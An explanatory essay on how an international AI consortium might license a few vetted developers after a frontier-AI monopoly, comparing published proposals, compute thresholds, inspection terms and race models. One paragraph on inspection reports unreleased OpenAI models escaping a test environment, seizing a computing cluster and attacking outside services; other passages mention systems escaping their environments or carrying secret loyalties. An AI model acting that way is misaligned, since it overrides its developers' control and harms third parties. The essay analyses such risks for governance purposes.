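# Licensing a first group of vetted AI developers after an international monopoly on frontier AI

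## The proposed monopoly and what its authors say about ending it

Several researchers have proposed that governments give one international consortium the sole right to develop the most advanced AI systems. The consortium would build these systems itself or through contractors. While this arrangement lasted (the exclusive phase), the states behind the consortium would prevent everyone else, including companies and individual governments, from developing such systems independently.

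An exclusive phase could end in several ways, or not at all. The consortium might choose a general opening, admitting every developer that meets a published standard in a single step. It might instead begin by granting first-tier licences to a few vetted companies or national laboratories, which could train models close to the frontier while other developers waited. The main proposals contain very little about this intermediate stage. They mostly cover how to set up the monopoly, so readers have to infer how a first tier would work from a few clauses on duration, permissions and the later use of chips and models.

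No such monopoly exists as of December 2026, and governments are discussing much less ambitious measures. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect them to take up comprehensive governance. On 19 November President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The next day his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

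### Frontier models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines one as a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks) that took more computing power to train than any before it and may pose risks to national security. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but would not count as one now.

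During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model's outputs fit the examples in the data. The finished numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who copies them can run or alter the model without paying to train it again, so the theft of one set of files could undo a monopoly.

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses as its yardstick the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip made for AI work, which it puts at about 990 trillion FLOP a second. At that speed, one chip would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). Actual runs spread the work over thousands of chips.

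A compute threshold is a legal limit expressed in FLOP. Belfield explains that regulators would rather set rules by what a model can do, but they often learn that only after training or even after release, whereas a developer knows the planned size of a run before it begins. Runs of this size are also hard to hide because they need huge, visible data centres and chips from very few suppliers. However, FLOP measure the compute used in training, not the ability of the resulting model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed level of ability to a third every year. Over five years, that is a factor of about 240, so a limit that isn't revised would soon permit models as capable as those it was meant to prevent.

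### Who would build and who would stand aside

The most restrictive of the monopoly designs is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue that a model can become dangerous during training, so inspecting finished models comes too late. They conclude that one institution should do all the advanced work, in an isolated and heavily guarded facility. Outside it, member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size (the paper suggests 10^24 FLOP) and would also control the supply of AI chips. Work on narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection would continue as before. Any state could join, and members would share the scientific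 and economic gains.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single centre could be inefficient and limit innovation, so they allow for a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction. These labs would be parts of MAGIC, not outside developers with a permit, so the network is not an early version of a first tier. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a consortium with the same name and exclusive mandate, along with a global cap on compute.

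Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a smaller coalition. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI" and models it on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invite other countries, including China, but the United States would hold just over half the votes. States that stayed outside but gave up frontier training would receive cheap access to some models and a share of the profits. States that refused to give it up would lose all AI-related trade.

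Private companies have a larger role in this plan than in MAGIC. The project would contract development to one or more of them (MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples) and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He wants "at least a short-term monopoly" mainly because a developer with no close rival could slow down, or stop for a few months, when AI systems begin to speed up AI research. He holds all this tentatively, and Forethought published the note as work in progress from research he does not currently plan to pursue.

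Belfield proposes to achieve exclusivity by buying chips. A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would first agree on a pilot project and place an advance order for the next generation of AI chips. It would then train one frontier model and, if that went well, build larger clusters step by step. In the fourth phase, the remaining private and national projects would merge into the partnership. Chipmakers would sell the newest chips preferentially to the partnership, and eventually perhaps only to it, so a company wanting to work at the frontier would have to join. Belfield is explicit that nobody would ban the outside projects. The likely members are the United States and allies such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and France. The partnership would exclude China because of the risk of espionage, although a fifth phase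 provides for agreements with adversaries on monitoring and verification.

These plans define "frontier" by very different amounts of computing. Belfield puts GPT-4's training run at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. MAGIC's suggested limit would have forbidden a run one-twentieth that size, while MacAskill's draft treaty sets its limit at 10^27 FLOP, fifty times GPT-4. Hausenloy and colleagues also expect to lower their limit as algorithms improve, and MacAskill would leave the number to the project. A near-frontier model is one above the ordinary legal limit but below what the consortium reserves for itself. None of the three designs fixes that upper boundary in FLOP, so a consortium that wanted to issue first-tier licences would have to set it.

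The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is based on the view that nobody, including an international project, should be building frontier AI yet. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Neither of the coalition's two organs, an Executive Council and a technical body, would be tasked with developing frontier models, so the draft would establish a prohibition that could later be lifted rather than a monopoly.

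### Expiry, release and permission

MacAskill's draft treaty would be "the basis of an interim arrangement", and definitive arrangements would have to follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. If AGI arrived in 2030, for example, members would have until 2035. The treaty's definition of AGI is demanding, requiring a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had been developed, and its decision would start the five-year period.

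However, the clause is weaker than it looks, because MacAskill does not specify what the definitive arrangements would contain. They could prolong the monopoly, replace it with licences or abolish it, and the draft sets no default if members fail to agree in time. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the overview of the companion notes, justifies the interim label on the grounds that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, and that such a body is safer if it rests on explicitly temporary rules. The label is therefore mainly a way to revisit who governs the project, and members could do that fully while still shutting out every outside developer.

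The MAGIC paper contains no end date, review clause or provision for readmitting other developers. The stages that Hausenloy and colleagues describe concern the consortium's own models, which would grow more capable only after the consortium had shown the existing ones to be safe. They also write of laying the groundwork for long-term regulation but don't describe that regulation. One of their security measures would make it harder to license other developers, because scientists at MAGIC would sign non-compete clauses against joining similar AI projects after they leave. The people best qualified to staff a first group of licensees could not do so unless the consortium released them.

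Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration. Review conferences would meet every three years, but amendments would need consensus on the Executive Council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could keep the halt in place. The conditions they suggest for lifting it include a research field with a record of several years in solving problems of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI development project. Something like a consortium might therefore follow the halt, in which case licences for outside developers would come later still.

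Belfield's design contains no reopening clause for the partnership in any of its five phases, but it does build in a kind of lag. Chipmakers would reserve the newest chips for the partnership "for a specified period", whose length he leaves open. Once the partnership had trained its model, it could sell or transfer those chips to licensed entities in the member states and move on to the next generation. Belfield expects a decision about the next step roughly every one to two years. If the cycle ran at that pace, the licensed entities would be using hardware about one generation old, which is close to what a first tier would need, though he does not draw that conclusion himself. The licensed entities would be companies or public agencies. They might also receive the finished model's weights, adapt the model to particular uses and sell access to it, under monitoring that stops them from copying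 it or adding dangerous capabilities. Companies outside the partnership could still train their own models below frontier scale.

MacAskill's draft has a similar route by which frontier technology could reach private hands without new training. The major decisions reserved to the project's members include when to release a model's weights and whether to transfer intellectual property, with the right to commercialise it, to one or more private companies. A firm that received such rights would have a strong position before the first licence was issued.

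The MAGIC paper suggests two thresholds for training runs, with national oversight above the lower one and prohibition "by default" above the higher. "By default" leaves room for exceptions, but the paper has no procedure for granting them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body may authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, though any member of the Executive Council can veto them. These exceptions are granted for a particular purpose, so a developer that obtained one would gain no general right to work near the frontier.

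MacAskill's permission clause comes closest to a first-tier licence. In his summary of the plan, members ban all frontier training outside the project, but under the treaty text a member country may train a model above 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and the country accepts oversight to verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. Non-members might also qualify, because the only training that counts against their good standing is a run above the threshold attempted without permission. They must also refrain from cyber attacks and other aggression against member countries. The condition on automating AI research fits an argument elsewhere in the Forethought series that an international project should limit only the most dangerous capabilities, AI research above all, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. But the clause covers single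 training runs, and it applies to countries, not the companies that would do the work. It has no criteria for judging a developer, no limit on how many may apply and no rule for choosing between them.

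## What a first-tier licence would permit

MacAskill's clause would let a country carry out one approved training run. A company building a business on near-frontier models, or a national laboratory with a multi-year research programme, would need a broader and longer-lasting permission. No published proposal defines such a permission for the period after a monopoly. Any definition must therefore be inferred from texts written for other purposes, mainly a draft treaty against large training runs, a plan for national regulators and two American legislative proposals.

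A first-tier licence is permission from the consortium for a named company or national laboratory to train its own models above the ordinary legal limit. It sets a higher training limit, a list of forbidden capabilities, rights of inspection, a duration and grounds for withdrawal. For example, a licence might let a laboratory train models with up to 10^27 FLOP for three years, on condition that none of them can do the work of an AI researcher and that inspectors can examine every run. The consortium would withdraw the licence if the laboratory built a forbidden model or obstructed an inspector.

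### The five terms

The training limit needs a counting rule as well as a number. *Article IV* of the draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and, separately, post-training runs above 10^23. (Post-training is further training after a model has learned from its main body of data, for instance to make it follow instructions.) Those numbers are far too low for a near-frontier licence, but a separate limit on post-training is useful because a developer with a limit only on its main run could shift effort to the later stage. The consortium would also have to add up runs that build on one another. If a laboratory trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and then continued from the same weights with another 10^27, each run would stay within a limit of 10^27, but the finished model would have used twice that.

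Compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, so the licence also needs a list of forbidden capabilities. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's plan for national regulators, would prohibit developers from building systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, systems that can escape the environment assigned to them, or systems that improve or develop other AI systems. A fourth prohibition would cover any system without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that it will not use its dangerous capabilities. MacAskill's shorter list, in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a companion note to his treaty, concentrates on AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, and adds other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Either list would need tests to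 determine which systems it covers. Read literally, ControlAI's ban on AI that improves AI would cover a coding assistant that fixes a bug in training software.

Article IV has the most detailed inspection rules, which apply to training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Before such a run, a state would have to send the treaty's monitoring agency all the training code and an estimate of the total compute, and give its staff supervised access to the data. The agency could demand intermediate copies of the model (checkpoints) and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour. It would keep what it learned confidential unless it found a violation, which matters to companies with trade secrets. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run would count as approved, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked. States could appeal against excessive delay,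 which matters because a delay could leave a licensee with a hundred thousand idle chips. MacAskill suggests going further, with regular capability audits during training and perhaps project supervisors on the company's staff.

A fixed-term licence would let the consortium reconsider a licensee without proving misconduct, and would give some protection against entrenchment. The length of the term should depend partly on how quickly the training limit goes out of date.

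A company that loses its licence must also lose the model's weights, or it could go on selling the model or adding to it. ControlAI would allow the regulator to revoke licences, delete the AI systems and pursue criminal charges, and MacAskill mentions a ban on further training and even prison. These penalties would do little to deter a national laboratory acting on its government's orders, so the consortium would also need some remedy against the home state. Article IV offers a milder procedure for lesser breaches, under which a state that discovered a training run above the limit would have to halt and report it, and could resume only with the agency's approval.

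### Contracts, access and other neighbouring arrangements

A first-tier licensee would choose which models to train, pay for the training and own the results. Companies could also work with frontier AI under several arrangements that don't require a first-tier licence. For example, a contractor would train a model for the consortium, as companies would under MacAskill's Intelsat plan, and the consortium would pay for the work and control the weights.

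The companies Belfield calls "licensed entities" would have a different kind of permission. Their licence would let them use one of the consortium's finished models but would give them no right to train a rival to it.

Approval for release covers one model, usually after its developer has trained it. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme of this kind, in which developers may give government agencies access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a programme for evaluating advanced AI. A favourable result under either scheme would not establish whether the developer could be trusted with its next training run. Certifying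 a country would establish only that its developers were eligible to apply.

These distinctions become harder to apply when a company fine-tunes a consortium model, which means training it a little further for a particular use. Suppose the consortium spent 10^28 FLOP on the model and the company adds 10^23. The company's own training is far below a licensee's limit of 10^27 FLOP, but the total is ten times that limit. Neither count is a sensible measure, because the company has done almost no frontier training and yet has a model stronger than any licensee could build from scratch. It would be better to treat fine-tuning as a form of access, with separate approval for changes that make the model significantly more capable. A company would not need a first-tier licence for this, and having one would not be enough.

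A licensee could get a similar benefit without access to the consortium's weights. As an ordinary customer of the 10^28 model, it could train its own model on the answers it received. Its model would gain some of the larger model's abilities while its training compute stayed within the limit. The compute limit would not prevent this, so the consortium would have to forbid it expressly or rely on capability tests.

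A developer may also want to exceed the ordinary limit for a single narrow purpose. Article IV would let the treaty's Executive Council exempt activities such as developing medical technology by a two-thirds vote, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues gives every council member a veto. A company that obtained an exemption for a diagnostic system would need a first-tier licence only if it also wanted to train general-purpose models.

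The most awkward case is a contractor that applies for its own licence. The definition allows one company to hold both a contract and a licence, provided that the licence covers only models it trains on its own account. But its engineers would know how the consortium had built its best model. If those methods made training several times more efficient, the contractor could use 10^27 FLOP to train a far more capable model than another licensee could, even without copying any files. The consortium could require separate staff for the two kinds of work, forbid the company to use the methods, or give it a lower training limit. Each rule would be difficult to enforce, and setting a lower limit would also require an estimate of how much the knowledge helped.

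### Permission or prohibition

MacAskill singles out AI research because he thinks automating it would make progress extremely fast. Developers would then move quickly from systems that are easy to control to superintelligence that might be very difficult to control, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive. He therefore wants the international project's monopoly to be narrower than in his earlier proposals, covering only training runs that exceed a compute threshold and are aimed at the dangerous capabilities. The Forethought note describes two ways of governing everyone else.

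In the first model, a company would need permission for any training run above the threshold. It would receive permission if the project trusted it and if it agreed to accept oversight and not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. In the second model, companies could do such runs without permission, but it would be illegal to use them to make a system that meaningfully improved the automation of AI research.

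MacAskill calls the permission model more restrictive and the prohibition model riskier. He doesn't explain why, but the reasons are fairly clear. A permission system shuts out any company that the project distrusts, even one that wants to build something harmless, and it makes trustworthy companies wait. Under a prohibition, the distrusted company can start at once. The authorities would have to find out what it was making, and they might not know until the model was finished, when somebody could already have copied the weights. Hausenloy and colleagues' objection to inspecting finished models applies fully here.

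The permission and prohibition models also differ in what counts as a breach, which MacAskill does not discuss. A company with permission promises not to *try* to improve the automation of AI research, whereas the prohibition applies to what the company actually makes. General-purpose AI systems may well get better at AI research because their developers trained them to write software and solve mathematical problems, so a licensee could keep its promise in good faith and still produce a forbidden system. A first-tier licence should therefore combine the permission model's advance approval with the prohibition model's condition on results. A licensee that produced a forbidden system in good faith would have to stop and hand it over, but need not face the same penalty as one that did so on purpose.

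MacAskill expects either system to be enforceable, mainly because so few companies could afford runs above the threshold. The hardware requirements partly support this. To finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, a developer would need about 117,000 H100 chips working at full speed, and more in practice. He also thinks companies would have little reason to cheat, because they could make large profits from permitted systems, a secret project would risk detection or exposure by whistleblowers, and the penalties could be severe. These reasons might well deter companies while forbidden systems offered only somewhat higher profits. They are less convincing if MacAskill is right that automating AI research could turn a small lead into a decisive one, because the prize for cheating would then be much larger than the profits at stake.

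The forbidden capability is also hard to define. One reader commented under the note that it would be difficult to draw a bright line around AI that can meaningfully do AI research. MacAskill's answer is that financial fraud is illegal even though no statute can list every form of it. A law can work without an exhaustive definition, but fraud involves deceit, and courts usually judge it after the event. The ability to do AI research comes in degrees. A developer needs to know before or during a run how much is too much, and a later conviction would not bring back weights that had already leaked.

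MacAskill also warns that the rules might miss some dangerous capability, and that third parties might add a forbidden one to a permitted model, for example by fine-tuning it. He accepts that these problems may be too hard to solve. He still thinks it could be worth accepting slightly more risk from dangerous capabilities to gain helpful ones, such as AI for forecasting, policy analysis or negotiating agreements.

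Only the permission model involves a licence, and it differs from a first tier in two ways. MacAskill would offer permission during the project's monopoly rather than after it. He also sets no limit on the size of a permitted training run, so a trusted company could in principle train a larger model than the project's own, as long as it avoided AI research and the other forbidden capabilities.

### Licences and charters in national proposals

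ControlAI would turn the existing national AI safety institutes into independent regulators with three kinds of licence to issue:

- A training licence would cover models above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would submit detailed plans for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that posed an unacceptable risk.
- A compute licence would cover cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP a second. They would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers were.
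- An application licence would cover developers who build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless they significantly increased what the model could do.

A consortium could use all three licences. The training licence is closest to a first-tier licence, and the application licence is a sensible way to cover companies that only fine-tune models. The compute licence would help inspectors notice a developer that split a large run between sites, because regulators would know about sites much too small to host a near-frontier run alone. A data centre running at 10^17 FLOP a second, the speed of about a hundred H100 chips, would need more than three years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. But ControlAI would let any developer that met the safety requirements go ahead, without limiting the number of licensees or admitting some before others, so its plan is a better guide to a general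 opening than to a first tier.

In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would impose a pause before any permissions took effect. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had made the required safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system or deploy an unreleased one. The ban on fine-tuning would temporarily close the route that troubles MacAskill.

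After the pause, companies would need two kinds of permission. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, which resembles a licence, and a separate approval for each model before deployment. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* mentions only the approval before deployment. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that developers would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. This is much broader than Article IV's supervised access to data. The department could also order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or make it inoperable. Companies that broke the rules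 could lose their authorisation and forfeit assets, and some individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill's forbidden capabilities overlap with MacAskill's. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, and prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. The scope of the permanent ban on superintelligence is less clear. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Under the launch definition quoted by Common Dreams, a system must *exceed* human performance across most domains, or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. A near-frontier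 model that only equalled people at most office work could therefore be illegal under the summary and legal under the launch definition. A consortium would have to make the same choice between matching and exceeding human performance in every licence it issued.

Neither bill has become law. The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Wilkins writes that the proposal is gaining support as Democrats prepare to take control of Congress, although it is unclear whether moderates will back it. Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The Trump administration also opposes this kind of control. The Standard describes Executive Order 14409 as ruling out mandatory licensing before release. Mondaq says only that the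 order expressly does not authorise any licensing or permit requirement, and Congress could still create one by statute.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, has proposed a charter for the company itself. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), from her office, says every AI company would need a charter to do business in the United States. Congress would decide whether to charter companies worth at least $1 billion, and a new federal authority would decide on smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would have to seek reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need separate approval before release. The plan is a legislative framework, not yet a bill, and it does not define "AI company". A valuation threshold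 would also be of little use to a consortium, because a national laboratory has no share price and a company's value does not indicate the size of its next training run.

Unlike these national schemes, a first tier is based on the assumption that an international body has already built more powerful AI than applicants are allowed to build. The tier's training limit is supposed to preserve that gap in capability.

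### How long a fixed training limit would hold

Suppose that the consortium's best model took 10^28 FLOP to train and that licensees may use no more than a tenth of that, 10^27. As training methods improve, licensees can reach the same ability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, a run of 10^27 FLOP after t years is equivalent to one of 10^27 × g^t FLOP at the starting level of efficiency. A licensee can match the consortium's model when that reaches 10^28, which happens when g^t = 10, or t = log 10 / log g.

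| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a licensee can match the 10^28 model | Limit after one year that would keep licensees at their original level | Initial gap needed for a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 9-fold |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 36-fold |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 256-fold |

The threefold rate corresponds to the estimate Scher and colleagues cite. The sixfold and sixteenfold rates are assumptions, included to test how sensitive the result is. The true rate is uncertain because researchers infer it from models that differ in data and post-training as well as algorithms, and gains on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Progress under a monopoly could be slower than in the past if outside developers had fewer chips for experiments, or faster if the consortium published its methods. The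 times in the table exclude the months the licensee's own training run would take.

If the gap were only threefold, the lower of MacAskill's figures for how far his project might scale up training, licensees could catch up with the consortium's model much sooner, in about 12, 7 or 5 months at the three rates.

Licensees that matched that one model would not necessarily have caught up with the consortium. If the consortium kept training at 10^28 FLOP and both sides had the same methods, licensees would stay a constant interval behind, roughly two years at the threefold rate and ten months at the sixteenfold rate. But if the consortium paused for a few months, as MacAskill wants it to be able to do, licensees would close part of that interval. With a tenfold compute gap, the consortium would probably still be ahead after a pause of that length, but at the faster rates it would not be ahead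 after a two-year pause.

The consortium could revise the limit, as the American bill's yearly adjustment and Article IV's provision for changing its thresholds would allow. At a sixteenfold yearly rate, though, licensees would close a tenfold gap about two months before the first annual review. To hold them at a constant level of ability, the consortium would have to lower the limit at each review, and companies that had bought chips for runs of 10^27 FLOP would resist. A ten-year term like that of Jayapal's charters would be unsuitable for a fixed limit, since even a threefold yearly gain compounds to about 59,000-fold over the decade. A licence of two or three years with a frequently reviewed limit would be more realistic. Even then, inspectors would mainly use the training limit to choose which runs to examine, and the consortium would need capability tests to decide whether a licensee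 could keep what it had built.

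## Arguments for and against starting with a few developers

Testing models and revising limits this often would take a lot of inspectors' time, which is the most practical reason to start with a small group. The main proposals don't argue for or against starting this way. The closest published debate is about whether one project or several should develop AGI. Its arguments need some adjustment here, because a first tier would add a few weaker developers alongside the consortium without replacing it. For example, if the consortium licensed three companies, four organisations would hold advanced models.

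### Inspection and learning

Belfield observes that frontier training runs are rare. Only a few companies can afford them, and each does one or two a year, because a run lasts months and ties up much of the company's computing power. Three licensees would therefore start about three to six runs a year. If few inspectors are able to judge such runs, having fewer runs would let them follow each one more closely. MacAskill relies on the same reasoning in his Forethought note on differential AI development.

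Chips and data centres are expensive, which is good evidence that the runs are rare. The claim that inspectors are scarce is a judgement, though a plausible one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes evaluating AI models as a young science and finds that no existing regulation or company framework defines precisely enough which capabilities developers must report and how to test for them.

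One objection is that a cap on the number of developers is unnecessary if cost already keeps the field small. Belfield expects international oversight to concentrate on five to ten companies without any cap. A cap could still become necessary, because more companies will be able to afford a given level of ability as training methods improve. But costs will also rise if the consortium keeps building larger models and raises the licensees' limit accordingly. Belfield projects that a frontier training run, which cost $10–100 million in 2024, could cost $10–100 billion within a decade. A cap would therefore help inspectors most if the consortium paused or slowed down and other companies caught up.

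Recent incidents support close inspection during development, because harm can begin before release. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. IFP, an American policy institute, describes the case in a report on automated AI research and mentions similar but less complex incidents disclosed by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI is one of the companies most likely to qualify for an early licence, so licensing only a few well-known developers would not be a safeguard in itself.

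Regulators could also learn from a small trial. They would be inspecting near-frontier companies for the first time, and faults in their procedures would be easier to correct with three licensees than with ten. However, three developers over three years would give only nine developer-years of experience. If each developer had a 5% chance of a serious failure each year, the chance of seeing none would be 0.95^9, or 63%. The absence of serious failures would therefore be weak evidence that the rules prevented them. The first licensees would also probably have more money and experience than later applicants, so their results might not apply to those applicants.

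Regulators would learn more from the trial about common problems, such as disputes over access to code, late reports, or two tests that give different results for the same model. They could investigate some of these without licensing anyone. IFP recommends shared testbeds for AI hardware, a data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify, and a prototype government facility for protecting model weights. A consortium could build all of these during the exclusive phase. Licensing would then be needed mainly to learn how companies behave under inspection when their own money is at stake.

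### Power and compliance

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes the fullest published argument that having several developers is politically safer. It argues that a single project would have more resources than any one of several rivals. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct, including any attempt to build secret loyalties into its models. Without competitors, it would also have less reason to sell its best systems widely, leaving everyone else relatively weaker. At the extreme, a small group could use the project to take permanent control. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise suggests that having multiple projects could remove much of the worry about a dominant one.

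Licensees would be a weaker check than the rivals in that argument, because they would have perhaps a tenth of the consortium's training compute and the consortium could withdraw their licences. Still, their engineers wouldn't need an equally powerful model to recognise a misleading safety claim, and customers would have a supplier other than the consortium. Forethought itself suggests a tenfold gap as one way to restrain a leading project, by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best. (Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as raw FLOP.) Whether a gap of that size would restrain anyone is a matter of judgement. A licensee would also need protection against losing its licence for criticising the consortium.

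Competition limits a company's power to do good as well as harm. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that when one company declines to sell a harmful product, a rival may sell it instead. He gives this as a reason to keep the number of leading companies very small if one wants both governments and the lead developer to have substantial influence. He does not take a side between one company and several.

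The prospect of a licence might also persuade companies to obey the rules during the exclusive phase. This would work only if they wanted a licence enough to give up secret training and believed that good conduct would improve their chances of getting one. MacAskill's Forethought plan already rewards countries that give up frontier training, and a licence would extend the reward to companies. Under the plan, those countries would share the profits from 10% of the project's equity, and members would promise not to use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty.

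Offering only a few licences would make the reward for good behaviour uncertain. If fifteen equally good companies competed for three licences, each would have a one-in-five chance, and a company that expected to lose would gain little by behaving well. The consortium could restore much of the incentive by promising to admit the others later on fixed terms. But the incentive would then come from that promise, and keeping the first group small would add nothing. The compliance argument is therefore a better reason to set a credible timetable than to create a first tier. It is also a prediction about incentives that nobody has tested in this setting.

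### Whether a few developers would race

Developers that compete to be first may neglect safety, and a small group might do so as readily as a large one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The enmity between teams, e, measures how much they mind losing. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

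Suppose that none of the n teams knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team reduces its safety, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, because the team already had a 1/n chance of winning. The gain and the added risk balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both 1, the risk is 0% for one team, 50% for two, 75% for four and 90% for ten. On these assumptions, going from the consortium alone to a first tier adds most of the risk, and expanding from four developers to ten adds only 15 percentage points.

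If losing is less painful, however, a small group would be much safer than a large one. With e at 0.25, four teams take full precautions and the risk is zero, while ten teams run a 60% risk. These conditions could describe a first tier in which all developers share some of the profits and none can gain a decisive lead. The model also has an exception in which extra teams can lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. With e at 0.5 and µ at 4, for example, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a risk of 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

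The number of developers matters more in a second theoretical model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which teams tend to imitate whichever strategy is succeeding. If two teams compete and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, unsafe behaviour spreads against the group's interest when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%. With more teams, the upper end of that range rises, because a larger group is more likely to include one team that skips precautions and wins.

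Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the argument to a model of three companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on research. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research spending, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk is 4.1%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of competition so that each company spends half its computing power on research. The model therefore can't show that three real companies would race this fast.

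Gan's comparison of remedies is more useful for designing a licence. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety only reduces the risk to 53.6%, and restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that applies to all. Audits like those in September's White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with six technology companies, don't slow the race, because each company still gains just as much from moving fast. If Gan is right, the consortium should put the same limit on the pace of development in every licence and not rely on inspections alone.

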